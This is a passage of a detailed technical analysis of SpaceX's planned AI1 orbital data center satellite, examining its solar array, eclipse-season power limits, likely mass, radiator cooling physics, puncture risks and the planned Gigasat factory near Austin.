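A defender of the plan can reply that the real constraints are speed and permits. SpaceX makes this argument on its Starmind page, where it calls orbit "the fastest way to scale" because power is getting harder to find on Earth. There are queues for grid connections and turbines, and Nishball and colleagues add that air permits delay gas plants. They estimate that opening a 200-megawatt site six months early is worth $400–500 million, so companies have good reason to pay a lot to avoid a queue.

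But this favors orbit only if orbit is faster than the other ways to avoid the queue, and SpaceX's record on the ground suggests that it isn't yet. The company opened the first part of its Colossus data center in 122 days, inside an old factory. In August, SemiAnalysis expected SpaceX to add 10 gigawatts on the ground in 2027, ten times the yearly rate the company hopes to reach in orbit by the end of that year. SemiAnalysis also expected it to keep selling large amounts of computing with only three to five months' notice.

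The premise could still come true later. Nishball and colleagues model an "Elon Musk scenario," in which data center construction on the ground peaks in 2028 and stays low for decades while chip production keeps growing. The cost of orbital computing then comes close to that of computing on the ground by the early 2030s, and demand for it could reach the high hundreds of gigawatts a year. This would require permits and equipment shortages to hold back construction almost everywhere at once, which is a lot to assume because a company that can't build in one country can usually try another.

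## The AI1 satellite as shown in June: structure, orbit, solar arrays and power

The AI1 satellite shown in the June video is 70 meters wide and 20 meters tall with its panels open, slightly wider than a Boeing 747-8. Its compute payload averages 120 kilowatts and peaks at 150, and SpaceX gives its "vehicle efficiency" as 70 kilowatts per ton. TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) gives an altitude of about 600 kilometers, while Musk said 600 to 800 in the video. He also called the design "kind of a draft version," and larger figures followed in July.

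These numbers are enough to roughly estimate the solar array's size and the satellite's weight. The array looks realistic, if a little small, but the weight is much harder to believe.

### The parts

Tesla North (2026) describes a schematic with solar arrays, a central compute module and liquid radiators that unfold in orbit. The arrays face the sun and power everything else. SpaceX says the compute module can take chips from any supplier. The radiators stand edge-on to the sun to absorb as little sunlight as possible. Their area is up to 110 square meters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing*.

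Musk expected the satellite's laser links to carry about a terabit per second in total, the same as ten Starlink links at van Berkel's figure of 100 gigabits per second each.

SpaceX's license application covers some parts that the video skipped. Its *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S* says the satellite will have redundant thrusters that reuse Starlink components, and dish antennas for backup radio. The thrusters will lift the satellite to its working orbit, keep it there, steer it away from other objects and dispose of it at the end of its life.

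AI1 will need to fire its thrusters often, because the thin air at that altitude creates a lot of drag on such large panels. In its May letter to the FCC, SpaceX modeled a 3-ton satellite and calculated that it would fall from 585 kilometers within 1.9 years after it stopped working. At its stated mass, AI1 would be lighter for its size than that satellite and would fall sooner.

### Panels for 150 kilowatts

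Musk said the design assumes 250 watts per square meter of solar array, and Quartz confirms that figure and gives the array's total output as 150 kilowatts. The area follows directly:

150,000 watts ÷ 250 watts per square meter = 600 square meters

If the panels ran the full 70 meters, they would be about 9 meters wide, which fits the published dimensions.

Sunlight in orbit carries 1,361 watts per square meter, so the array would convert about 18 percent of it into electricity. That efficiency suggests the cells are silicon, like those in ordinary rooftop panels. Silicon cells convert roughly a fifth of the sunlight in orbit, and an array loses some of that to heat, wiring and the gaps between cells. Many other satellites use cells with several layers of gallium arsenide and similar materials, which convert about 30 percent but cost far more per watt.

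Van Berkel assumes that Starlink's panels are 30 percent efficient and produce about 400 watts per square meter. With that output, AI1 would need only 375 square meters of panel. But at SpaceX's figure for output per square meter, a gigawatt of AI1 satellites would need about 5 million square meters, and only the silicon industry makes solar cells in anything like that quantity. It makes sense for SpaceX to accept a larger array in exchange for cheap cells.

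The array's output equals the payload's peak draw, so nothing is left for the rest of the satellite when the chips are at their peak. Turyshev estimates that the electronics that convert and distribute a solar array's output lose 5 to 12 percent of it, which would leave AI1 with 132 to 143 kilowatts. At their average draw of 120 kilowatts, the chips would leave 12 to 23 for the coolant pumps, lasers, thrusters and flight computers.

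Turyshev also expects panels to lose 5 to 25 percent of their output over their working life. Musk didn't say whether 250 watts per square meter applies to new panels or old ones. If it applies to new ones, an old AI1 might not be able to supply 120 kilowatts. That may not matter much, since some of the chips will also have failed by then and stopped drawing power.

The satellite in the May letter would have a larger margin. If it has 700 square meters of panel, it would produce 175 kilowatts at the same output per square meter. The letter doesn't mention AI1 by name, but SpaceX sent it only ten days before the video.

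### Why the average is lower than the peak

Musk compared the payload to Nvidia's GB300 rack, which he said peaks at around 140 kilowatts. He said it was "almost impossible" to keep a rack at that level, and that about 120 kilowatts was a more reasonable average. Dahl said the average was based on xAI's experience with its own workloads.

Chips draw the most power when all their arithmetic units are busy. They often have to wait for data from memory or other chips, and while waiting they still use power, but less. Van Berkel reports that even in well-tuned training runs, chips achieve only 40 to 70 percent of their maximum calculation rate.

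The average also fits the hardware. *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters*, by the data center contractor Introl, breaks down the rack's power draw by component. Eighteen compute trays draw about 6.5 kilowatts each, and the network switches and power supplies add a little over 4, for a total of about 121 kilowatts.

Batteries could cover short peaks. Running at 150 kilowatts instead of 120 for ten minutes takes an extra 5 kilowatt-hours, much less than the satellite needs to get through an eclipse.

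### Three months of eclipses

At 600 kilometers, the eclipses of a dawn–dusk orbit all come in a single season each year.

The orbit is a ring about 9 percent wider than the Earth. When the ring directly faces the sun, no part of it passes behind the Earth, but if it tips by more than about 24 degrees, its far side enters the Earth's shadow. A sun-synchronous orbit at this altitude leans about 8 degrees away from the poles, and the Earth's axis leans 23.4 degrees. Around one of the two solstices, these angles add up to about 31 degrees, so the satellite passes through the shadow on every orbit.

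The longest eclipses would last about 21 minutes of each 97-minute orbit, according to Turyshev's formula. The eclipse season lasts about three months, from early May to early August if the satellites cross the equator northward at dusk, or from early November to early February if they do so at dawn. The satellites would have to fly above about 1,400 kilometers to avoid eclipses entirely, but the highest sun-synchronous orbits in SpaceX's May letter are at about 1,000 kilometers.

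To run 120 kilowatts of chips for 21 minutes, the battery has to deliver about 41 kilowatt-hours, or roughly half the capacity of a large electric car's battery. Its full capacity has to be larger than that, because deep discharges wear batteries out and batteries lose capacity with age. Turyshev's ranges for both effects and for the energy a battery stores per kilogram give a weight between 220 kilograms and 1.3 tons. The weight is probably nearer the low end. AI1 would go through about 1,400 eclipses a year, compared with about 5,400 in an orbit with one every lap, so SpaceX could discharge the battery more deeply.

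A bigger battery would not fully solve the problem, because the panels also have to recharge it. When eclipses are longest, the panels are in sunlight for only 79 percent of each orbit, so their 150-kilowatt output averages 118 kilowatts. That is less than the chips alone use, even without any losses. For at least five weeks a year, an AI1 with these specifications could not sustain its stated average power.

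SpaceX could slow the chips down during those weeks or turn them off in the shadow. Turning them off in every eclipse would lose only about 4 percent of a year's computing and would save most of the battery's weight. However, up to a fifth of the satellites in a ring would be off at any moment, so the network would have to keep moving work between satellites. The chips would also heat up and cool down far more often, which strains solder joints.

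Satellites would get less sunlight in the 30-degree orbits that SpaceX wants for half of its constellation. A satellite there can spend about 36 minutes of each orbit in the dark, and AI1's array would then average only about 94 kilowatts. SpaceX told the FCC that it plans different versions of the satellite for different orbits, and AI1 appears to be the one for sun-synchronous orbits.

### How much AI1 would weigh

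SpaceX hasn't published AI1's mass. Its ratio of 70 kilowatts per ton implies about 1.7 tons if the ratio is based on average power, or 2.1 tons if it is based on peak power.

An ordinary rack would take up most of that mass. Williams, writing for TechRadar, gives the mass of Nvidia's earlier GB200 rack as 1.36 tons, and Introl gives about the same for the GB300. Launching such a rack unchanged would leave only 0.35 to 0.8 tons for 600 square meters of panels, the radiators, the batteries, the thrusters and the frame.

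Van Berkel lists Starlink V3 at 2 tons with 250 square meters of panels. AI1 would weigh about the same but carry 2.4 times the panel area, a rack of chips and a liquid cooling system. It would save the weight of Starlink's large antennas, but those would have to be very heavy to offset the added equipment.

Independent estimates of the mass vary widely:

- **Turyshev** calculates 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, so a satellite with 120 kilowatts of computing would weigh 4.1 to 7.1 tons. Part of the gap comes from his radiators, which would cover about 300 square meters at that power, nearly three times the area SpaceX plans.
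- **Mach33**, a research firm, scaled up the proportions of Starlink V3 and arrived at about 5.4 tons for a 100-kilowatt satellite, according to *Satellite GPU Capacity Scaling*, a set of unsigned research notes. Almost half of that is solar array.
- **Dwarkesh Patel**, the podcaster who interviewed Musk in February, is more optimistic than SpaceX. He estimated 85 kilowatts per ton for a complete satellite, as *Compute Hardware Mass per kW_IT* reports. He assumed that a quarter of the mass would be chassis.

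SpaceX's own May letter points to a heavier satellite. A 3-ton satellite with AI1's payload would provide 40 kilowatts per ton at average power and 50 at peak power. Even the 175 kilowatts its larger array might produce would be only 58 kilowatts per ton.

The best reply to these doubts is that nobody would launch an ordinary rack. Weight hardly matters on the ground, so manufacturers use steel cabinets, sturdy trays and heavy connectors that technicians can pull out and replace. The rack also contains power supplies that turn alternating current into direct current, which are unnecessary in orbit because solar panels already produce direct current. According to *Compute Hardware Mass per kW_IT*, also unsigned, a rack without these parts might weigh 350 to 650 kilograms. This estimate is rough, and it starts from a figure of 800 kilograms for the network switches, which seems too high when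 the whole cabinet weighs 1.36 tons. In its cost study, Forethought assumes that hardware for orbit is 17 percent lighter than on the ground in its median case and 54 percent lighter in its optimistic one. A 1.36-ton rack would then weigh about 1.1 tons or 630 kilograms, so only the optimistic case falls within the 350 to 650 kilogram range.

SpaceX can also save weight on the panels. Ground panels need glass and frames to survive wind and hail, while the May letter describes Starlink's arrays as flexible and lightweight. *Satellite GPU Capacity Scaling* gives 100 to 120 watts per kilogram for arrays that have flown and suggests that SpaceX would need more than 200 for its lightest designs. At 200 watts per kilogram, AI1's panels would weigh only 1.25 kilograms per square meter, including hinges and supports. The highest figure in Turyshev's survey of existing spacecraft arrays is 165 watts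 per kilogram.

The budget below combines these figures. The light column uses 200 watts per kilogram for the array and the lowest estimate for everything else. The middle column uses 120 watts per kilogram and values near the middle of each range. The radiator figures use Turyshev's range of 2 to 10 kilograms per square meter. The batteries are large enough to run the chips at 120 kilowatts through the longest eclipse.

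| Part | Light | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Solar arrays, 150 kilowatts | 750 kg | 1,250 kg |
| Stripped rack | 350 kg | 500 kg |
| Radiators, 110 square meters | 220 kg | 660 kg |
| Batteries | 220 kg | 430 kg |
| Total | 1,540 kg | 2,840 kg |

Neither total includes the satellite's frame, thrusters, propellant, lasers, coolant pumps or shielding. The light column leaves about 170 kilograms for these parts if AI1 weighs 1.7 tons, or 600 kilograms if it weighs 2.1. The middle column is already well over 2.1 tons without them. So 70 kilowatts per ton isn't impossible, but SpaceX would have to keep the mass very low on every line, and it probably calculated the ratio from peak power.

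"Vehicle efficiency" might also refer to the mass of the satellite without its compute payload. Adding a stripped rack would then bring the total to about 2.1 to 2.8 tons, closer to both the middle column and the May letter. SpaceX doesn't define the term, so this is only a guess.

The first AI1 seems more likely to weigh around 3 tons than 1.7. At 3 tons per satellite, a gigawatt of capacity would weigh about 25,000 tons instead of the 14,300 implied by SpaceX's ratio. Launching it would take about 75 percent more Starship flights if mass limits how many satellites each flight can carry.

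### Is it simpler than a Starlink satellite?

Musk's claim that AI1 is "much simpler" than a Starlink satellite depends mainly on the parts SpaceX can leave out. He listed customer antennas, dish antennas and many laser links among the parts that complicate a Starlink satellite. AI1 still needs thrusters, some lasers and the backup dishes in the license application.

SpaceX also plans to reuse a lot of Starlink V3. Dahl said AI1 would use the same solar technology on a larger scale, and TechSpot reports that the thermal management system also draws on V3. This should save development time, and SpaceX knows how to build such parts in large numbers. But V3 itself had little flight history in June, since SpaceX planned to start launching it later in the year.

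On the other side, SpaceX has to add:

- a full rack of AI chips, and the electronics to feed it more than 100 kilowatts;
- more than twice the panel area of Starlink V3, which has to fold up for launch and open without jamming;
- liquid radiators that also unfold, with shielding against micrometeoroids;
- pumps and redundant coolant loops that have to run for years without maintenance.

Most satellites avoid active cooling because it takes so much mass and power, astronautics professor Hugh Lewis said in a June press article reposted by the blogger paserbyp. The main exceptions, he said, are spacecraft that carry people. Lewis, who also warned that elaborate cooling gives a satellite more ways to fail, expected AI1 to have a "relatively high failure rate" compared with Starlink satellites. A redundant coolant loop reduces the risk from a single failure but adds weight.

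SpaceX has some experience with this kind of cooling, because its Dragon crew capsule also pumps coolant through radiators. But engineers can inspect Dragon when it returns to Earth after each mission, while an AI1 would have to work for about five years without inspection or repair.

Musk is probably right that AI1's radio equipment is easier to design than a Starlink satellite's, but designing AI1 to keep working looks harder. A Starlink satellite that loses one antenna can still provide some service with the others, but an AI1 that loses both coolant loops would have to shut down its chips.

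## How AI1 is meant to shed its heat

Heat from AI1's chips starts out on the same path as it does on the ground. The most powerful AI racks already use liquid cooling, in which a pump moves liquid through channels in a metal cold plate on each chip, carrying the chip's heat away. On the ground, the liquid then goes to a cooling tower or a large fan unit, where the outside air takes the heat. On AI1, it would flow through large, thin panels that radiate the heat away. Jeremy McCaslin of Synopsys, which makes engineering software, describes the same path in Semiconductor Engineering's *Orbital Data Centers Are Souped-Up Satellites*.

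Heat flows only from hotter things to colder ones, so each step uses up a few degrees. Turyshev adds these steps together to get the temperature of the chip:

chip temperature = radiator temperature + the drops across the chip package, the cold plate, the coolant loop and the radiator panel

Most of the design is a compromise over the radiator's temperature. A colder radiator keeps the chips cooler, but a hotter one radiates far more heat per square meter.

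### What SpaceX has disclosed

SpaceX has disclosed little about the cooling system beyond its 110 square meters of liquid radiator, redundant loops and shielding against micrometeoroids (fast-moving grains of rock that can puncture a spacecraft). In July the Starmind website listed the same specifications, plus shielding against orbital debris, according to Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*.

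These descriptions leave out the radiator's temperature and the coolant's name. They also don't specify whether 110 square meters is the area of the panels or the total radiating surface, which would be twice as large if both faces of each panel are exposed.

According to the article that paserbyp reposted, Hugh Lewis, the astronautics professor who doubted AI1's reliability, expects the coolant to be ammonia, which the International Space Station also uses. TechSpot also considers ammonia more likely than water. Lewis pointed to water's freezing and boiling points. Boiling is not much of a problem in a sealed loop, but freezing could be. If SpaceX turned the chips off during an eclipse to save battery weight, a radiator weighing 6 kilograms per square meter would cool from its working temperature to 0 °C in roughly seven minutes, and the longest eclipses last 21 minutes. Ammonia stays liquid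 down to −78 °C, but at 50 °C it must be kept at about 20 times atmospheric pressure to stay liquid, so the pipes and joints have to be strong.

The amount of coolant is manageable. Removing 120 kilowatts takes about 2.4 kilograms of ammonia per second if the liquid warms by 10 °C as it passes the chips. A pump that is 50 percent efficient would need a little under a kilowatt to push that through a loop with a pressure drop of one atmosphere. Forethought reports that Google and Meta, which run some of the most efficient data centers, use about 7 to 10 percent of their electricity for cooling, or 8 to 12 kilowatts for a rack like this one. So SpaceX's claim that cooling AI1 takes a tenth as much power seems plausible.

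### How hot the radiators would be

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the radiated power in watts, and A is the area of the radiating surface in square meters. T is the surface's temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that compares the surface with a perfect emitter. Good radiator coatings reach about 0.9. σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.

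A radiator emits heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a 10 percent rise, say from 300 to 330 kelvins, makes it radiate 46 percent more heat.

Suppose that 110 square meters is the area of the panels and that both faces radiate, which makes 220 square meters of surface. To shed 120 kilowatts with an emissivity of 0.9 and no heat coming in from outside, the temperature has to satisfy

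T⁴ = 120,000 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 220)

which gives 322 kelvins, or 48 °C. For the 150-kilowatt peak, the answer is 340 kelvins, or 67 °C. If only 110 square meters radiates in all, the temperatures rise to 382 and 404 kelvins, both hotter than boiling water.

But a radiator near the Earth can absorb heat from direct sunlight, sunlight reflected by the Earth, and the infrared light that the Earth gives off. AI1's radiators stand edge-on to the sun, so they should absorb almost no direct sunlight. In a dawn–dusk orbit they can stand edge-on to the Earth at the same time, but the Earth is so large and close that it still fills about a quarter of the view from each face.

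White radiator paint reflects about nine-tenths of sunlight, but it doesn't help much against the Earth's infrared, because a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. With Forethought's values for the Earth's temperature and the paint, each square meter absorbs about 52 watts of infrared and at most 9 watts of reflected sunlight, probably less because the ground below a satellite on the day–night line gets only weak, slanting sun. Over both faces, these figures add up to about 13.5 kilowatts, which the radiators have to emit along with the heat from the chips.

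| Surface that radiates | Heat from AI1 | Ignoring the Earth | With heat from the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 m² (both faces) | 120 kW | 48 °C | 57 °C |
| 220 m² (both faces) | 150 kW | 67 °C | 74 °C |
| 110 m² in total | 120 kW | 109 °C | 114 °C |
| 110 m² in total | 150 kW | 131 °C | 136 °C |

Forethought's formula for absorbed heat mistakenly applies the paint's low absorption of sunlight to the Earth's infrared as well, where Turyshev correctly uses the emissivity. Forethought also assumes that the sun shines fully on one face, and the two differences nearly cancel. Its formula gives 56 °C for AI1 at 120 kilowatts.

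### What the chips can tolerate

Forethought puts the highest useful coolant temperature at 40 to 60 °C, because modern chips slow down at around 83 to 85 °C and run 15 to 25 °C hotter than their coolant. In *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026) estimate that Nvidia's Rubin chip could take coolant at up to 60 °C before slowing down, based on its published operating conditions, which include coolant at 45 °C. Their upper limit is the same as Forethought's, although they assume hotter chips.

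The coolant returning to the chips should be at about the radiator's average temperature, because it is slightly warmer than the panel around it but leaves from the panel's coolest end. If SpaceX's figure of 110 square meters were the total radiating surface, the coolant would return at about 114 °C, which is hotter than the chips are allowed to get. Either SpaceX is counting the panel's area and radiating from both faces, or the figure is wrong.

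Even then, the radiators could shed only about 125 kilowatts at 60 °C, enough for the chips at their average draw but little else on board. At 45 °C they could shed about 102 kilowatts. At peak power they would settle at 74 °C, which is too hot, but the panels and coolant take several minutes to warm up, so they could absorb short bursts.

The satellite's own structure probably makes this worse. A radiator that stands edge-on to the sun is exposed to the warm backs of the solar arrays. Turyshev lowers his estimate of a radiator's output by 10 to 30 percent to account for such obstructions and imperfect pointing. With the 15 percent reduction from his worked example, AI1's radiators would reach about 71 °C at average power.

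Hotter coolant also makes the chips less efficient. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Rubin would use about 29 percent more energy per token (a word or part of a word) with coolant at 60 °C than at 45 °C, because warmer transistors leak more current and need a higher voltage. Its clock would also run about 14 percent slower. They extrapolated from a single published operating point, so the percentages could be well off. Still, making the radiators smaller and hotter to save weight would mean that a satellite with a fixed power supply answers fewer requests.

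A heat pump, the machine inside a refrigerator, could avoid the compromise by letting the radiators run hotter than the coolant. Radiators emit about 50% more heat at 80 °C than at 45 °C. But a perfect heat pump would need at least 13 kilowatts to move 120 kilowatts of heat up those 35 degrees, and a real one might need twice that. AI1's array has only 12 to 23 kilowatts to spare, and the radiators would also have to emit the pump's power as heat. Forethought considered the idea and judged that it wasn't worth the trouble.

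The simpler solution is a bigger radiator. To keep the coolant at 45 °C while shedding 120 kilowatts, AI1 would need about 130 square meters of panel with a clear view, or about 157 with Turyshev's 15 percent reduction. At the middle of his range for radiator weight, the extra panels would add 120 to 280 kilograms. That is a lot for a satellite that already seems too light on paper, but it would require no new technology. The higher power that Musk announced in July, about 160 kilowatts on average according to Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), would require an even larger radiator.

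Turyshev's figure of 300 square meters of radiator is also closer to SpaceX's 110 than it appears. His formula counts all the surface that radiates, so it is fairer to compare his 300 with 220, which is SpaceX's figure counting both sides of the radiator.

### Why the space station's radiators are so much bigger

The International Space Station sheds about 70 kilowatts through 422 square meters of radiator, Tom's Hardware reports, citing SemiAnalysis. That is about 166 watts per square meter. At its average power, AI1 would have to shed 1,091 watts per square meter, more than six times as much. Critics often treat this difference as evidence that SpaceX's numbers can't be right.

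Temperature explains nearly all of the difference. The station has to keep people comfortable, so it collects heat from cabins at room temperature. A water loop inside the station passes that heat to ammonia loops outside, and the temperature drops at each transfer. Forethought reports that the ammonia leaves the radiators at about −40 °C. At that temperature, a panel emits about 300 watts per square meter of panel, counting both faces, which is a quarter of what it would emit at 57 °C.

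Heat from the Earth widens the gap, because both panels absorb about 123 watts per square meter of it, which cancels 40 percent of the cold panel's output but only 10 percent of the warm one's. After subtracting it, the station's panels shed about 178 watts per square meter, or 75 kilowatts from all 422 square meters. This is close to the reported 70 kilowatts partly by luck, because −40 °C is the temperature at the outlet and the rest of the panel is warmer, while the station's radiators also absorb some sunlight. But the same law gives sensible answers for both spacecraft, so AI1's smaller radiators don't depend on new physics.

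The station's radiators are a much better guide to weight. Forethought estimates that they shed about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, the radiators for one AI1 would weigh more than 9 tons, several times the weight SpaceX's figures imply for the whole satellite.

### Is cooling in space impossible?

A popular objection is that a data center can't work in space because there is no air to cool it. The blog post *AI space datacenters are literally impossible* (2025) points out how much chips on Earth depend on air. An ordinary processor's heatsink has about 0.6 square meters of surface for air to flow over, and many data centers chill the air first.

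Ariel Ekblaw, a co-founder of the space construction company Rendezvous Robotics, said in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) that space "is not cold in the way that the common conception thinks it is," and compared servers in orbit to little volcanoes. A vacuum is a good insulator, which is why a thermos flask has one between its walls. SpaceX's statement that heat "radiates freely into the vacuum of space" is true, but it makes cooling sound easier than it is.

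The calculation supports Ekblaw's point that cooling is hard, but not the claim that it is impossible. The blog post *Cooling in Space* (2026) starts from the same concern, works through the radiation law, and concludes that cooling is "definitely doable."

Heat shouldn't limit the size of a solar-powered data center, because its radiators can be much smaller than its solar array. All the heat from the chips arrives as sunlight on the solar panels, and each square meter of AI1's array produces only 250 watts of electricity. A square meter of two-sided radiator at 57 °C sheds more than four times that. If engineers can launch and unfold the array, the area of the radiators shouldn't stop them. Building more satellites doesn't change the ratio of radiator area to array area. The ratio rises only when parts of a large structure start to block each other's view of space.

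### Weight, punctures and wear

Musk has dismissed doubts about cooling by pointing to Starlink. In March he told SpaceNews it was "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space," since it had more than 10,000 satellites in orbit, as Tom's Hardware reports. Starlink's record is good evidence that SpaceX understands the physics and can build for a vacuum, but weaker evidence about AI1, because Starlink satellites handle much less power. Even Starlink V3 has an array of only about 50 kilowatts by Forethought's figures, a third of AI1's.

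The Forethought study is the most optimistic independent study of cooling for orbital data centers. Its proposed radiator uses thin carbon-fiber panels painted white, with 50 percent added to the weight for pumps, pipes and fluid. The conservative version runs at 20 °C and sheds about 175 watts per kilogram, while a lighter version at 40 °C sheds about 360. Radiators would then make up 8 to 13 percent of a satellite's mass and 2 to 4.5 percent of the total cost of an orbital data center, less than operators on the ground spend on cooling.

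Nobody has flown a radiator like that at this scale. NASA's Marshall center has built and tested carbon-composite radiators on the ground, and Forethought infers that a full system using them would shed about 90 watts per kilogram. The middle estimate for AI1's radiators, 660 kilograms, already assumes about 180 watts per kilogram. Forethought's panels would need about 139 square meters at 40 °C to shed 120 kilowatts, and AI1's would be smaller. SpaceX is therefore counting on lighter and hotter radiators than anyone has demonstrated.

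Forethought calculates that radiators no better than the station's would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, and $1.7 billion at $50 per kilogram. It puts cooling on the ground at about $3 billion per gigawatt. Cheap launches could therefore make up for heavy radiators, though each rocket would carry fewer satellites.

Punctures are harder to buy a way out of, because a hole can drain a whole coolant loop. Turyshev gives the chance of getting through a mission with no punctures as

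P₀ = e^(−φAT)

where φ is the number of punctures per square meter per year, A is the exposed area and T is here the length of the mission in years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that φ is one per 10,000 square meters per year. A satellite with 110 square meters of radiator would then have about a 5 percent chance of at least one puncture in five years. In a one-gigawatt fleet of 8,300 satellites, that would mean about 440 punctured radiators.

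The true rate depends on the altitude and the shielding, and could be much lower. Forethought reports no confirmed debris failures in about 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink operation. That is reassuring about satellites in general, but less so about coolant loops, because a small hole that would usually take very little power from a solar panel can drain all the coolant from a loop.

Designers usually divide a radiator into sections with valves between them, so that a leak drains only one section. The valves and sensors add weight and can themselves fail. The effect of a leak also depends on how the redundant loops share the cooling, which SpaceX hasn't explained. If both loops run through every panel, AI1 could lose one and still run at full power, but it would have twice as much piping that could be punctured. If each loop has its own half of the panels, losing one would leave enough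 radiator to shed about 62 kilowatts at 60 °C, so the satellite would run at roughly half power.

The radiators first have to unfold. Coolant has to cross every hinge through a flexible hose or rotating joint that survives the shaking of launch and then holds pressure for years, whereas a solar array needs only wires across its hinges. The pumps have to run for about 44,000 hours over a five-year life. SpaceX can test pumps for long periods on the ground and include spares on the satellite, so pump life looks more like a question of cost and failure rates than of feasibility.

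Coatings also degrade in orbit. White paint slowly darkens and absorbs more sunlight, which is a serious problem for a radiator in full sun. AI1's radiators are edge-on to the sun, so they would warm by only about 2 °C if their absorption of sunlight tripled. A loss of emissivity would raise the temperature more, because the panels would radiate heat less effectively. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8, the bottom of Turyshev's range, would raise the temperature at average power from 57 to 66 °C. That is above the 60 °C limit, although by then some of the chips would have failed and stopped producing heat.

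### Putting the chips behind the solar cells

Gaalema and colleagues propose eliminating pumps by spreading the chips across the whole solar array instead of packing them into a rack. Each panel is about 1.7 meters square, with solar cells on the front, a small package of chips in the middle and a radiator on the back. Each panel produces about a kilowatt for computing. A satellite would have 16,000 panels in a grid 20 meters wide and 2,200 meters long, for a total of 16 megawatts. The team estimates that the satellite would fit in one Starship and weigh 150 tons, which works out to more than 100 kilowatts per ton.

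The back of each panel is a vapor chamber, a flat, sealed container with a little water inside. Heat from the chips boils the water at low pressure. The vapor spreads through the chamber, condenses on the cooler parts and gives up its heat there. A fine mesh draws the liquid back to the chips, the way a paper towel soaks up a spill, so the chamber needs no moving parts.

This works at mild temperatures because the heat is never concentrated. Even with solar cells more efficient than AI1's, each square meter of panel must shed only about 370 watts. Under nearly ideal assumptions, one face can radiate that at around 24 °C in a 600-kilometer orbit. The practical design lets some heat leak through from the solar cells and runs at about 35 °C, with the chips at about 40 °C. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that at that temperature, Rubin-like chips would use about a quarter less energy per token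 than with coolant at 60 °C. A puncture would also disable only one panel, or one kilowatt out of 16,000.

The disadvantage is that almost everything has to be new, from the thin solar cells to the chip packages. Panels would exchange data over copper links to their neighbors, which suits a model divided for this layout but not a standard Nvidia rack, whose 72 processor packages must be close together. SpaceX, by contrast, can design AI1 around existing racks. Gaalema and colleagues also assume that their satellite would never pass through the Earth's shadow at 1,000 kilometers. At that altitude, Turyshev's formula gives eclipses of up to about 13 minutes in part of the year, long enough for the water in such thin panels to freeze, so the chambers would have to survive repeated freezing and thawing.

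*Cooling in Space* also puts the radiator underneath the solar panels, and Gaalema and colleagues report that the start-up Sophia Space is developing flat tiles that combine solar cells, chips and passive cooling. If SpaceX designs its own chips for orbit at Terafab, it could choose a similar layout for a later satellite. For AI1, it accepted pumps, hoses and hot radiators so that it could use hardware Nvidia already sells.

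## The Gigasat factory and the target of one gigawatt a year

SpaceX plans to make AI1's solar cells and assemble the satellites at Gigasat, about 30 miles east of downtown Austin. Musk's companies own or have under contract roughly 1,000 acres there, according to Connect CRE's *SpaceX Bastrop County Plant Could Reach 11M-SF*.

SpaceX could eventually build 11 million square feet (about a million square meters) of space on the Gigasat site, slightly more than Tesla's car factory near Austin. Most reports give this figure as the factory's size, but Tesla North's *SpaceX Just Unveiled Its First AI Satellite* calls it "building potential."

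SpaceX already has a plant on the site, beside FM 1209. It makes Starlink internet kits for customers to install at home, as Musk says in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*. The plant presumably makes many kits, since SpaceX added 1.6 million consumer subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *算力狂飙、星舰高飞！SpaceX财报会* (2026), which includes a Chinese translation of the company's October earnings call. But SpaceX makes its Starlink satellites in Redmond, Washington, so building satellites would be new to Bastrop.

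### From silicon to satellite

Tom's Hardware reports that Gigasat would make solar ingots, wafers and cells, circuit boards and other electronics, as well as Starlink equipment and the AI1 satellites themselves. The usual way to get from silicon to a solar-powered satellite is this:

1. A furnace melts very pure silicon, and a machine slowly pulls one large crystal, the ingot, out of the melt. SpaceX would presumably buy the purified silicon, since the list of products starts with ingots.
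2. Thin wires coated with diamond cut the ingot into wafers a little over a tenth of a millimeter thick. The cuts turn a good part of the silicon into dust.
3. Other machines add traces of elements such as phosphorus to the wafer, so that light falling on it drives an electric current. With metal contacts and a coating that reduces reflection, the wafer becomes a solar cell.
4. Workers or robots connect the cells and mount them on panels, which for AI1 have to fold up for launch.
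5. The final assembly line joins the panels to the compute module, radiators, batteries and thrusters, and technicians test the finished satellite.

One AI1 would need about 18,000 solar cells if each were 182 millimeters square, a common size for rooftop panels. Building a gigawatt of satellites a year would take about 150 million cells, or nearly five a second around the clock. Large solar factories already make cells at that rate.

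One likely reason SpaceX wants to make its own silicon cells is security of supply. China makes most of the world's wafers and cells, so a tariff or an export ban could hold up the whole satellite production line. The need for light panels doesn't explain the decision, because SpaceX could buy cells and mount them on its own lightweight panels.

Another possible reason is that SpaceX could make the wafers thinner. At 0.13 millimeters, the silicon in AI1's 600 square meters of array would weigh about 180 kilograms. Halving the thickness would save about 90 kilograms, or 5 percent of a 1.7-ton satellite. Thinner cells also bend more easily and usually tolerate radiation better, because the electric charges have less damaged silicon to cross. But they break more often during manufacturing and absorb a little less light. SpaceX may accept those drawbacks because it has to launch every kilogram,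 while manufacturers of rooftop panels have little reason to accept them to save a few hundred grams per panel.

### A rate, not a total

In the June video, Musk said SpaceX would try to reach "an annualized rate of a gigawatt per year" by the end of 2027. Some reports presented this rate as the amount of computing power to be in orbit by that date. Tom's Hardware, for example, opens its article with a target of 1 gigawatt of orbital capacity by the end of 2027, although it quotes Musk's exact words later. Cooke (2026), in *Musk’s SpaceX eyes 11M sf “Gigasat” factory in Bastrop County*, writes that SpaceX aims to launch 6,500 satellites by then.

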